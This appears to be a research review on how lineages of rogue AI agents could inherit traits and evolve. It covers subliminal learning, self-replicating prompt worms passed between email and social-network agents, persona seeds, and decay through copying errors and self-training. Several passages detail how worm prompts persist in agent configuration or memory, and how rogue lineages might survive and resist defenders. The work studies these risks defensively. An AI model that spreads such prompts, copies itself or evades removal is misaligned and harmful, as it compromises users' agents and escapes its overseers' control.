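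Adopting outside tools is a form of horizontal transfer, and it can bring in unwanted code. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best of six models refused to install it only 7.3% of the time. A warning in the prompt raised that model's refusal rate to 69%. Rogue agents that swapped tools could gain useful abilities quickly, but they would also be easy to infect, which defenders might exploit.

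The memory comparison can't show exactly what caused the change, because any long block of coding advice might have made the model less likely to refuse, whether or not it came from the agent's own experience. *SEABench* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the study didn't trace individual failures to particular steps in an agent's development, and proposes a benchmark that does this for changes to memory, skills and controlling files. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in agents whose memories came only from harmless tasks. Attacks on these agents succeeded more often soon after they began saving experience, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

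As with goals, small losses of safety could add up over many copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation lost 1% of its safety, about 40% would be gone after 50 generations. This assumes that every generation loses the same share and that nothing restores it. In these experiments, however, safety sometimes collapsed at once and sometimes levelled off.

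### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up traits from training data that doesn't mention them. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and call it subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists after filtering out everything except numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

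Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, a student trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers. Filtering out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, didn't prevent this. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or a closely matched one, and it disappeared when the student read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them.

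Because of these limits, agents that share only text couldn't use the effect, and a lineage that moved to an unrelated model would lose it. It could matter for a lineage that fine-tuned its copies on its own output. The copies could inherit their parent's habits even if defenders inspected the training files and found nothing suspicious.

The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open-weight models it depended on the size of the adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one. The untrained model named it in about 9%.

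Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. Nief and colleagues' result is compatible with this proof, which doesn't guarantee that the movement will be large enough to change behaviour. They didn't test OpenAI's models, where the original effect was most reliable, because the company doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

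### Measuring evolvability

With so many channels, testing the model alone could miss most of what a lineage would inherit. Rana and Singh therefore propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to developers' existing checks. It would examine the whole agent for the five properties of their evolutionary loop, which include autonomous copying and access to the outside world.

Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merged models came from. They would release an agent only if it met fixed conditions, such as passing shutdown tests and being unable to rent cloud servers or deploy itself without supervision. They would also sign each version digitally so that they could revoke it later.

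No data support the proposal, and the five properties form a checklist rather than a measurement. Researchers could borrow a numerical measure from biology. For example, if agents that send ten more messages a day than average produce copies that send six more than average, the copies have inherited about 60% of the difference. Researchers could calculate this for any trait in a population with good lineage records, including Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic agents.

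Lineage records would be most useful before an escape or soon after it, because rogue agents would have no reason to keep signing their copies. Investigators could still compare a captured agent with the last recorded version to see which parts had changed.

### Lewontin's conditions together

Experiments have demonstrated each of Lewontin's conditions separately in AI agents. Agents vary as they collect notes and edit their code. Improvements to an agent's scaffold carry over when someone copies the scaffold, even if the copy uses a different model. Agents also reproduce at different rates. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents in a simulated world reproduced without being told to, some as soon as they had enough energy and others after building up reserves. They all started from the same conditions, so these differences in timing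 need not have been heritable.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the simulated markets combined all three conditions, but their designers set the rules for which agents became parents. The Palisade agents copied themselves, but without measured heritable differences.

One experiment combined the conditions for natural selection without anyone choosing the survivors, though only in tiny models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze started a population of 100 from a model that rarely copied itself correctly. Each model carried a short program, its genome, which trained a new model to reproduce the same program, and mistakes in reproducing it became mutations. Every model had the same amount of compute. Whatever it didn't use for its own training went towards producing offspring, and the next generation was drawn at random from all the offspring.

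Models that copied themselves efficiently and accurately left more descendants, even though nobody scored them. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations accounted for most of the gain, and both spread through the whole population. In an earlier version, Hintze had favoured models that trained quickly, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained took over, and the population died out in the next generation.

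The ancestor in these experiments had about 27,000 parameters and did nothing except reproduce. Hintze used Claude to write a genome that could tolerate mutations, and a sandbox ran the code and supplied the computing power. A rogue agent would have to find and keep its own computers, and no experiment has yet combined the three conditions in agents that do this.

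## Prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent

A prompt that spreads between agents doesn't need its own computers, because the agents that host it already have them. An agent reads a message that includes an instruction to repeat it, and copies the text into its next email, post or note. Another agent reads that and does the same. The replicator is the text or, in some experiments, an image. The agents don't copy themselves or transfer any model weights.

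Prompts can spread between agents because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from its owner. A self-replicating prompt is an injection that also gets the agent to pass it on. It resembles a virus, which relies on a cell's machinery to reproduce. The model is mainly the environment the prompt spreads through, and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes such prompts from worms that use a model of their own to break into machines.

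Most of the agents in the experiments belong to people and are not rogue, but rogue agents that read one another's messages could pick up prompts in the same way. This horizontal transfer could be very fast. If rogue agents read messages every half hour and copied themselves once a month, a prompt could pass through about 1,440 generations for each generation of agents. The prompt might carry a useful trick, or it might harm the agents as it spreads, like the particles in Lewontin's fungus.

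### The basic reproduction number

Whether a prompt takes off depends on R0, its basic reproduction number, which here counts the agents that one infected agent infects:

R0 = contacts per agent per day × chance of transmission per contact × days before removal

Removal happens when someone deletes the text, the agent's memory drops it, or the agent shuts down. The number of infected agents tends to grow if R0 is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1.

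Suppose an infected email assistant writes to ten new people a day, all of whom use similar assistants. Each email has a 20% chance of passing on the prompt, which stays active for two days. R0 is 10 × 0.2 × 2, or 4, and one case could lead to about 1,000 in the fifth generation. The email company then installs a filter that cuts the chance of transmission to 5%, which brings R0 down to 1. It also starts cleaning mailboxes within a day of infection, and R0 falls to 0.5. An outbreak that starts with one assistant will now infect two on average, including the first. Cleaning the mailboxes without the filter would have left R0 at 2, and the prompt would have kept spreading.

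R0 describes only the start of an outbreak. Once three quarters of the assistants have the prompt, three quarters of the emails go to assistants that are already infected, so a prompt with an R0 of 4 infects only one new assistant per case. Ten emails to the same two colleagues would count as only two contacts.

### The 2024 experiments

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, derived a threshold of this kind for agents that chat in pairs. In each round, software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. Only the agent asking the question could infect its partner. If β is the chance that it does so, γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, and *c* is the share of agents carrying the image, then

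d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The infection dies out whenever β is no more than 2γ, because R0 is then at most 1. An agent asks the question in half of all rounds and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R0 is β/(2γ). With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, R0 would be 4, and the infection would level off at 75% of agents. Raising γ to 0.5 would lower R0 to 0.8, and the infection would die out.

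The team then tested 256 simulated agents that ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images. They placed an altered image in one agent's album. By round 16, between 88% and 94% of agents had produced the harmful output at least once, and by round 24 more than 99% had. The albums normally held ten images and dropped the oldest as new ones arrived. When albums held only two images, agents recovered sooner, and for one altered image the share of agents producing the harmful output in round 16 fell from 78% to 54%.

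In the largest simulation, the image reached almost all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. To reduce computation, Gu and colleagues started with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's opening figure describes a single starting agent. By their formula, starting from one agent would add about 14 rounds, even if every transmission succeeded and no agent recovered. The spread would still be fast, but the result doesn't show that an outbreak from one agent would survive its first few rounds, when one failed transmission could end it.

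Prompts can also spread through email. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm. It spreads among assistants that look up old emails when they draft new ones. An assistant stores the infected message, later retrieves it as background for a new email, and copies the prompt into that email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients*, the version announced in 2024 targeted assistants that used models such as Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

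In a later revision, the team built mailboxes for 20 employees of the energy company Enron from 2,000 real emails and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write the drafts. When the assistant could consult 20 old emails, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts leaked private data and passed the prompt on, which is the source of the 20% in the example above. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from only a subject line, because it retrieved the infected message less often.

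The 20% figure applies only if the recipient's assistant also stores incoming mail and automatically uses it. All the tests were in a laboratory, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that they establish feasibility, "not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems".

Cohen and colleagues also passed the prompt along chains of 20 mailboxes to test how well it survived repeated copying. More than 90% of chains still had a working, exact copy at the eleventh mailbox, but only 40% to 80% did at the twentieth, depending on how much other mail the assistant was reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the prompt almost perfectly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was down to 64% by the end. The researchers assumed that every assistant retrieved the infected message, so these tests measured copying accuracy, not R0.

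Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The prompt reached all 10 agents by turn 4.7 on average, all 20 by turn 6.3 and all 50 by about turn 11. A town five times as large took little more than twice as long to infect, as one would expect when each infected agent can infect others. Infections grew almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

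The prompt lasted only if agents kept recalling it. The software gave them three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model rated each one. One version of the prompt raised its own rating and spread throughout the town. A version without this feature died out after about three turns because other memories displaced it.

More capable models may spread self-copying prompts more easily, because a model that follows long instructions precisely will also copy a harmful one precisely. In early 2024, Gu and colleagues tried a text prompt on their LLaVA agents and it infected none of them, whereas text prompts spread easily among GPT-4o agents that autumn. The prompts and set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. But Lee and Tiwari also found that GPT-4o produced fewer garbled copies than the older GPT-3.5 and carried out the attack more reliably once infected.

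### Newer agents and open networks

A prompt has more chances to spread and more places to persist among OpenClaw agents than in a simulated town. An OpenClaw agent wakes every 30 minutes by default, checks its inboxes and other sources, and decides whether to act (Lahiri, 2026, *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*). The agent can also rewrite the files that hold its standing instructions, so a prompt written into those files would outlast any one conversation.

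*AgentWorm* (2026) tested this on a closed network of OpenClaw agents. A single message started the infection. The infected agent wrote the prompt into its core configuration, so it survived restarts, and then sent it to every new agent it met. Across five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful task, 63% of attacks succeeded, and the prompt kept spreading over several steps. The models varied widely in resistance, but all were vulnerable through skills, the add-ons that agents install. A similar attack worked on another scaffold, Hermes Agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a prompt that spread between different scaffolds without being adapted to each one.

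The 63% is the chance of transmission, which is only one of the three factors in R0. If it held for every contact, an infected agent would need to meet an average of about 1.6 vulnerable agents before the prompt is removed for R0 to reach 1. That is a small number, but nobody on the test network was trying to remove the prompt.

The largest real network of such agents so far is probably Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within three days, it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that security researchers traced these to only about 17,000 human owners, and that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. There may therefore have been far fewer separate hosts than accounts.

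Accounts of how often agents visit Moltbook also differ. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a file with instructions for agents to check the site every 30 minutes, while *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* puts the interval at about four hours. That is the difference between 48 visits a day and about 6. All else being equal, R0 would be about eight times higher with the shorter interval, which could be enough to make a prompt spread instead of dying out.

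Agents on Moltbook download instructions from the site's server on each visit and follow them. A change to those instructions could alter the behaviour of every active agent within hours, without any agent infecting another. When many agents on the site start doing the same thing, they may therefore have picked it up from a shared source rather than from each other.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts telling other agents to do something were common. Risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced norms, which might discourage readers from following the instructions. The study shows that agents encounter one another's instructions, but it had no records of what they did after reading a post. Without those records, nobody can tell how often agents obey the instructions or pass them on, so nobody can calculate R0 from the study.

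### Persona seeds

People can also carry a self-copying text between AI systems. Adele Lopez described a possible case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. It concerns chatbot personas that talk about spirals and awakening and often claim to be conscious. Users post long manifestos that these personas write, some of them on Reddit, and share "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time.

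A seed has to pass through more steps than an email worm. Suppose 1,000 people read a seed and five of them try it. If it works half the time, and one in five users it works for posts a new seed, R0 is 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. Apart from the success rate, these figures are invented, because nobody has measured the other steps.

The evidence that seeds spread this way is weak. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Lopez found the cases by searching through accounts without a fixed sampling method, and the search would have missed people who tried a seed but posted nothing. Lopez found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear how much the user had encouraged the persona. Several readers also disputed the claim that most cases harm the user.

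The timing suggests that something other than seeds caused much of the growth. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, and thinks the main cause was an update to ChatGPT on 27 March. If the updated model tended to produce these personas unprompted, thousands of similar cases could have appeared at once without spreading from one user to another. One reader noted that Anthropic's Claude models drifted into similar spiritual talk, although their training data probably predated the ChatGPT cases. Personas can resemble one another because similar models produce them, so resemblance doesn't establish common descent.

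Raymond Douglas's essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona could sincerely wish its user well while the text that produced it spread in ways that harmed the user. Counting personas also wouldn't give the number of replicators, because a thousand friendly personas might come from one seed, from many, or from none.

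### Contagion or evolution

However far prompts spread, they evolve only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions. The 2024 experiments and the reports on seeds compare as follows.

| | Altered versions | Inheritance of the changes | Competition between versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues | None in the main runs, where agents passed on the same image | No changes to inherit | One image per run |
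| Cohen and colleagues | Arose, but counted as failures | Not tracked | One text per chain |
| Lee and Tiwari | Arose, but counted as failures | Not tracked | Two versions, in separate runs |
| Lopez | Users and chatbots wrote many versions | Plausible, but without records of descent | Not measured |

The scoring in two of these experiments hid the variation that evolution would need. Cohen and colleagues counted only exact copies of the instructions, though they acknowledged that an altered text might still work. In some of the chains they counted as broken, the instructions may have kept spreading in altered form. Other chains probably carried text too damaged to work. If copying damages the text often enough, selection can't preserve even the best version, a limit called the error threshold.

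The tests show that wording can affect how well a prompt spreads. Versions that differed only in a harmless opening paragraph had very different chances of retrieval, from about 20% to 77% in one setting. But a copy counted as successful if it reproduced the instructions, even if it dropped the opening paragraph. An assistant that wrote its own opening would therefore pass on the instructions but lose the wording that had made the prompt more likely to be retrieved.

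The two prompts that Lee and Tiwari tested come closer to a heritable difference in fitness. One included text that kept the prompt in an agent's memory, and an agent that repeated the whole prompt would also pass on that text. If both prompts had started in the same town, the persistent one would almost certainly have displaced the other. That would have shown selection between two prompts that the researchers wrote, but not that a better version could arise as agents copied the prompt.

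Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets showed selection among prompts that a model kept rewriting, but the experimenters' software copied those prompts. In the worm experiments, agents copied the prompts themselves, but nobody checked whether the text improved. No study has yet combined selection among rewritten prompts with copying by agents.

Douglas proposes a test of whether selection acts strongly on persona seeds in the wild. If it does, distinct strains should appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on Reddit. The strains might also differ in how much harm they do. If seeds and personas still look much alike by then, that would be evidence against strong selection, though Douglas acknowledges that too few generations may have passed. Distinct strains would be ambiguous evidence too, because people can deliberately write seeds for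 different audiences. Companies also replace their models every few months, which could wipe out even a well-adapted strain.

A laboratory experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers could release a harmless self-copying text, such as a request to pass on a rhyme, in an isolated network of agents that were free to reword it. They would record every copy and its source. After 50 generations, they would release the latest versions and the original in equal numbers among agents that had seen neither. If the later versions had a selection coefficient of 0.10, their share would rise from 50% to about 72% in ten generations. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment in many separate networks, since a poor version can spread widely if a well-connected agent happens to pick it up.

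They would also need a control network in which software delivered every copy to the same number of agents, whatever its wording. The text would still change there, because models tend to reword text in particular ways, but versions that were better at spreading would not get more copies. If versions from the free network then spread better than versions from the control, selection would have improved them. If both spread equally well, and better than the original, the models' rewording would be the cause. If neither spread better than the original, the experiment would have shown only that the text can spread.

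The researchers could then add a filter like the one Cohen and colleagues built, which checks whether a model's output closely resembles its input. Their filter caught every worm in their main tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. In the new experiment, a similar filter would remove exact copies but leave reworded ones, which would favor text that still worked after agents had reworded it.

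## Whether copying errors and self-modification would degrade a lineage

Text that still works after rewording has an advantage wherever agents reword what they pass on. But constant rewording could also destroy what made a text successful. A lineage of rogue agents might decay through copying errors, harmful edits that agents make to themselves, or training on its own output. If damage built up faster than selection removed it, the agents would get worse at surviving, and warnings that they could evolve to be more dangerous would matter much less. Nobody has followed a rogue lineage long enough to find out, so the evidence comes from mathematics, viruses, digital organisms and laboratory tests on language models.

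### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve the best version of a molecule, and the same reasoning applies to a prompt. Suppose the best version leaves *A* copies per generation and every altered version leaves *B*. The prompt is *L* tokens long, and each token has a probability *q* of coming through a copy unchanged. The whole prompt comes through intact only if every token does, which has a probability of *q*<sup>L</sup>. Intact prompts therefore multiply by *A* × *q*<sup>L</sup> per generation. Altered prompts multiply by *B*, because in this simple model further changes make them no worse and almost never restore the original. The best version keeps a lasting share of the population only if *A* × *q*<sup>L</sup> is greater than *B*. If σ (sigma) stands for the best version's advantage, *A*/*B*, the condition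 is

σ × *q*<sup>L</sup> > 1

This rule applies to the earlier example, in which one faulty copy in twenty cancelled a new variant's advantage. In that case, σ was about 1.045 and 95% of copies were intact, so the product was 0.993.

Now suppose a language model paraphrases a 500-token prompt every time an agent copies it.

| Chance that a token changes | Copies with no changes | Advantage needed if every change does harm | Advantage needed if one change in ten does harm |
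| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% | 152 | 1.65 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 12 | 1.28 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.05 | 1.005 |

At a change rate of 0.5% per token, the best version would have to leave about 12 times as many copies as the altered versions to persist, and few improvements to a prompt could give it that advantage. At 0.1%, it would need to leave only about 65% more, but it might still be in the minority. If it left twice as many copies as the altered versions, for example, it would settle at about 21% of the population.

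The last column is probably closer to the truth for prompts, because a paraphrase usually keeps the meaning. Biologists make a similar allowance for harmless mutations. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calculates an error threshold for short RNA molecules by treating all sequences that fold into the same shape as equally fit. *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution* notes that some mutations are effectively neutral, which is one reason the limit need not have stopped very early life. In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, a model rewrote the prompts at every replacement and the agents still became much more accurate, which suggests that useful instructions can survive rewriting.

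A prompt that gets agents to copy it word for word does even better. In the worst email chain that Cohen and colleagues tested, 40% of prompts were still intact at the twentieth mailbox. This means roughly 95% survived each copy, so an advantage of about 1.05 would be enough to offset the copying errors.

Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily kill a population. If intact prompts left three copies each and altered ones left 1.5, a change rate of 0.5% would eliminate the intact version, but the altered prompts would keep multiplying. Selection also continues past the threshold, as Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) showed in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*. It then favours the altered versions, which copy themselves more slowly but are harmed less by further errors.

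RNA viruses persist despite high error rates. *Viral quasispecies* (Domingo and Perales, 2019) reports that one well-studied virus makes about one error for every 10,000 letters it copies. At that rate, a genome of 30,000 letters would be copied without error only about 5% of the time. Coronaviruses have a proofreading mechanism that makes copying about 15 times more accurate, which would raise the figure to about 82%.

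### Files that copy exactly

Software can correct copying errors far more reliably than a coronavirus can. An agent that copies a file can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and compare it with the original's. If even one bit has changed, the checksums will almost certainly differ, and the agent can send the file again. The 119-gigabyte model in the Palisade tests contains nearly a trillion bits. If an average of one bit in a trillion flipped during transfer, more than half of the copies would contain an error, but checksums would catch practically all of these faulty copies.

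The same check works for code, notes and prompts that software copies as files. The error threshold is therefore a serious obstacle only for text that a model retypes or rewrites, such as a message passed from agent to agent.

Exact copying also removes copying errors as a source of variation, so a lineage that used it could change its weights only by training, merging or compressing them. Some populations of Hintze's tiny models evolved towards the same state, surviving a high mutation rate by switching off their own mutation. For an agent that carries its own files, most decay would have to come from changes the agent makes itself.

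### Muller's ratchet

A small population can also decay through bad luck, even when selection favours its best members. The geneticist Hermann Muller described how this happens in organisms that reproduce without sex, and biologists call the process Muller's ratchet. Suppose the agents in a lineage carry harmful changes, and only a few agents carry the fewest. If those few all lose their servers in the same week, the next-best group becomes the best that remains. Without a way to undo changes, the lineage can't return to its former state. Later accidents can then remove the new best group too, leaving the lineage with still more harmful changes.

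In the standard model, a population of *N* has about *N* × e<sup>−U/s</sup> members in its least damaged group, where *U* is the average number of new harmful changes per copy and *s* is the fitness lost to each one. If copies pick up one harmful change every two generations and each change reduces fitness by 10%, the least damaged group makes up about 0.7% of the population. That group would have about 6,700 agents in a population of a million, but only about seven in a population of a thousand, few enough that an accident could remove them all.

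Selection is less effective at removing slightly harmful changes from small populations. As a rough rule, it reliably removes a harmful change only if the change reduces fitness by more than 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size. A population of fifty agents could therefore accumulate many changes that each reduce fitness by 1%, while a population of ten thousand would usually lose such changes.

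In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) deliberately produced this kind of decay. They started 24 separate lines from each of two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, and kept the number of viruses as low as possible at every step so that selection had little chance to act. After about 25 generations, average fitness had fallen in both sets of lines. This was an extreme test, since most natural populations aren't reduced to so few individuals every time they reproduce.

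A rogue lineage would be most likely to degrade if it were small, edited itself often and had no contact with other lineages. An agent that hid by running one copy at a time and replacing it with a single successor would fit this description, so hiding this way would also make it more likely to decay. Agents that exchanged code would be safer, because a lineage with a damaged tool could take a working one from another lineage. Sex protects animals and plants in a similar way. A lineage that kept its old versions could also undo accumulated damage by restoring one of them.

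### Survival of the flattest

When harmful changes are common, the fastest replicator may lose to a slower one that tolerates changes better. Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape. The fast replicator sits on a narrow peak, where any small change sharply lowers its fitness, while the slower one sits on a lower, broader hill, where most of its offspring are almost as fit as it is.

Harris includes a formula for this effect in his review of biological evolution. For a type whose fitness depends on two traits, long-run growth is

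*f* × 2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

where *f* is the height of the peak and ν (nu) is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. Suppose the narrow peak has a height of 2 and is only as wide as a typical mutation, so that ν is 1. The broad one has a height of 1.5 and is five times as wide, so ν is 0.04. Without mutation, the narrow type would win by 2 to 1.5. With mutation, the narrow type's growth falls to about 0.76 per generation and the broad type's to about 1.23, so the faster replicator would shrink while the slower one grew.

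Sanjuán and colleagues saw this pattern in the two virus populations, which had adapted to the same cells for about 100 generations. One population contained the fastest replicators but also many unfit viruses, while the other, more robust population had more uniform, middling fitness. The faster population won when they competed under normal conditions. When the researchers added 5-fluorouracil, a drug that causes mutations, the robust population won at concentrations above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second drug produced a similar shift. The robust population had also lost less fitness in the 24-line experiment.

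*On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes the same reversal in viroids, small RNAs that infect plants. A fast but brittle viroid outcompeted a robust one until researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* had already shown this effect in software, using 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs. The populations in each pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other. According to Caltech's account of the work, when mutation is frequent, a slower replicator can beat a faster one if mutations harm it less.

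A rogue agent's equivalent of a broad hill might be a short, plain prompt that works on many models and still makes sense after rewording. A long prompt tuned to one model might spread faster in a laboratory where nothing else changed, then fail once its hosts switched models. Defenders who reworded all messages between agents would be copying a medical strategy called lethal mutagenesis, which uses drugs to overload a virus with errors. They should expect resistance, since poliovirus has responded to one such drug by copying itself more accurately, and a lineage could also resist by becoming more tolerant of errors. Harris's formula is a better guide to accidental changes than to deliberate ones, because it assumes random, reversible mutations, and he doesn't think that assumption suits AIs that design their successors.

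### Agents that edit themselves

Deliberate changes can also degrade an agent, because an edit that helps with one task may weaken an ability the agent needs later. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that changed their workflows, skills, weights or memories, and found some loss of earlier abilities with each type of change.

The workflow test used customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A language model started with a workflow built for simple tasks and repeatedly rewrote it to fix failures on harder ones. It tended to add checks that could be sensible individually but together made the agent reject valid actions or give up on tasks it could have finished. With GPT-5.1 doing the rewriting, the final workflow solved 41.8% of the simple tasks. Telling the model to preserve the original workflow's main objectives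 and habits raised this to 52.8%, and raised the score on the hard tasks from 23.9% to 33.4%. The comparison doesn't include the original workflow's score, so it doesn't show how much the agent had forgotten.

The other losses were small. One agent kept a limited store of skills and deleted the least used when it ran out of room. After studying algebra, geometry and number theory in that order, it scored 82.6% on algebra, compared with 84.4% for a version that merged similar skills and protected useful ones. A small model that trained itself on three medical subjects, one after another, scored 29.4% on the first, compared with 30.5% when training protected the weights most important for that subject. Both experiments had only three stages, so we don't know whether the losses would keep growing.

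Yu and colleagues also offer a reason to expect forgetting. If an agent is already well adapted to its old tasks, a small update raises its error on them by about

(η²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*

where η is the size of the step, *g* is the direction of change that the new task calls for, and *H* measures how sensitive the old tasks are to change in each direction. Doubling the step quadruples the damage. But an update does almost no harm if it alters only things the old tasks don't rely on, so forgetting depends on how much the tasks overlap as well as on how much the agent changes.

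A rogue agent could forget skills it no longer needed without harm, but losing an essential skill that it seldom used could endanger its lineage. For example, an agent that had spent six months selling spam from one server might lose the ability to set up another, and selection couldn't act on the loss until somebody shut the first server down.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's progress showed that self-editing doesn't have to end in decline. But that system tested every new agent on the skills its designers cared about, and it kept the old agents. For rogue agents, the test would be survival, which is harsher but gives much less detail about what went wrong.

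### Training on their own output

Models that train on text they wrote themselves can lose abilities even if no one edits them badly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that repeated training of this kind causes model collapse, in which a model's output becomes less varied and eventually unlike the original data. The paper illustrates this with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. Any number that didn't come up then has a probability of zero and can never return. On average, about one of the six numbers disappears in the first round.

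When each model in a lineage learns from text its parent generated, rare patterns are the first to be lost. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that average performance can look stable during this loss, and that factual accuracy and established skills can decline later. Each successor also tends to exaggerate its parent's habits. According to *ForTIFAI* (2025), generated text would contain too many common patterns even if the model had learned its data perfectly, and the next model learns from that skewed text.

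Researchers soon found that keeping the original data in the training mix prevents much of the collapse. If each new die took half its weights from the original fair die and half from the latest rolls, no number's probability could fall below one in twelve. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that collapse comes sooner when model-written text makes up a larger share of each round's data. A rogue agent would seldom have its model's original training data, but it could download public text and mix that in.

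Later experiments have had more mixed results. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 50,000 samples of Python code, then trained each of ten generations on its predecessor's output. The code became steadily more erratic and harder for the starting model to predict. This is a sign of drift, but an agent's survival would depend more on whether the programs still ran.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one kind of rapid collapse to a software setting. Programs that generate text make random choices based on a starting number called a seed. When every request shared one seed and every generation reused it, the models kept choosing the same phrases, and training reinforced them. Changing the seed each generation kept two small models' output varied through the third generation, with about 98% of four-token sequences still unique. Some reports of fast collapse may therefore be due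 more to this setting than to self-training itself, although three generations are too few to rule out slower decay.

The damage from the repeated seed was also partly heritable. Correcting the setting after three generations restored most of the variety, but 46% of the affected model's answers still opened with the same phrase. A careless default in a rogue agent's scaffold could similarly damage the weights of all its descendants.

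Self-training can stay useful for longer if the model's output is filtered by whether it worked for a task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two models with about seven billion parameters on their own output for ten generations. Compositionality, the extent to which the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts, rose at first and then fell. Keeping only text that worked for a task prevented the fall, but discarding text at random did not. A rogue agent could apply a similar filter by training only on records of jobs that succeeded, judged by evidence from outside the model, such as a paid invoice or a working server.

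*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which a generator's old outputs return to it as examples. Data cleaning and output filtering help in some cases, but the paper proves that they can fail in others.

An agent could degrade even if it never trains. *RAG Collapse* reports that a model's responses also collapse when the documents it retrieves are its own writing, as they might be for an agent with a large file of its own notes.

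### Repair by testing, backup and replacement

The best reply to the decay argument is that agents can repair themselves in ways that viruses can't. They can test a copy before relying on it, restore an earlier version or download a fresh open-weight model. Each of these could stop decay, but they affect what the lineage has learned in different ways.

Testing preserves the most. In the earlier example of a 500-token prompt with a change rate of 0.5%, every change does harm and only 8% of copies are intact. If a test caught 90% of the damaged copies, about 47% of those that passed would be intact, and the advantage needed would fall from 12 to about 2.1. The agent would have to make about six copies for each one it accepted. A test that caught 99% would lower the advantage needed to about 1.1, but the agent would have to make about 11 copies for each one it accepted. Useful adaptations survive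 this process only if the tests cover them. The agent could also damage its own tests, and a test that passed everything would let later faults through.

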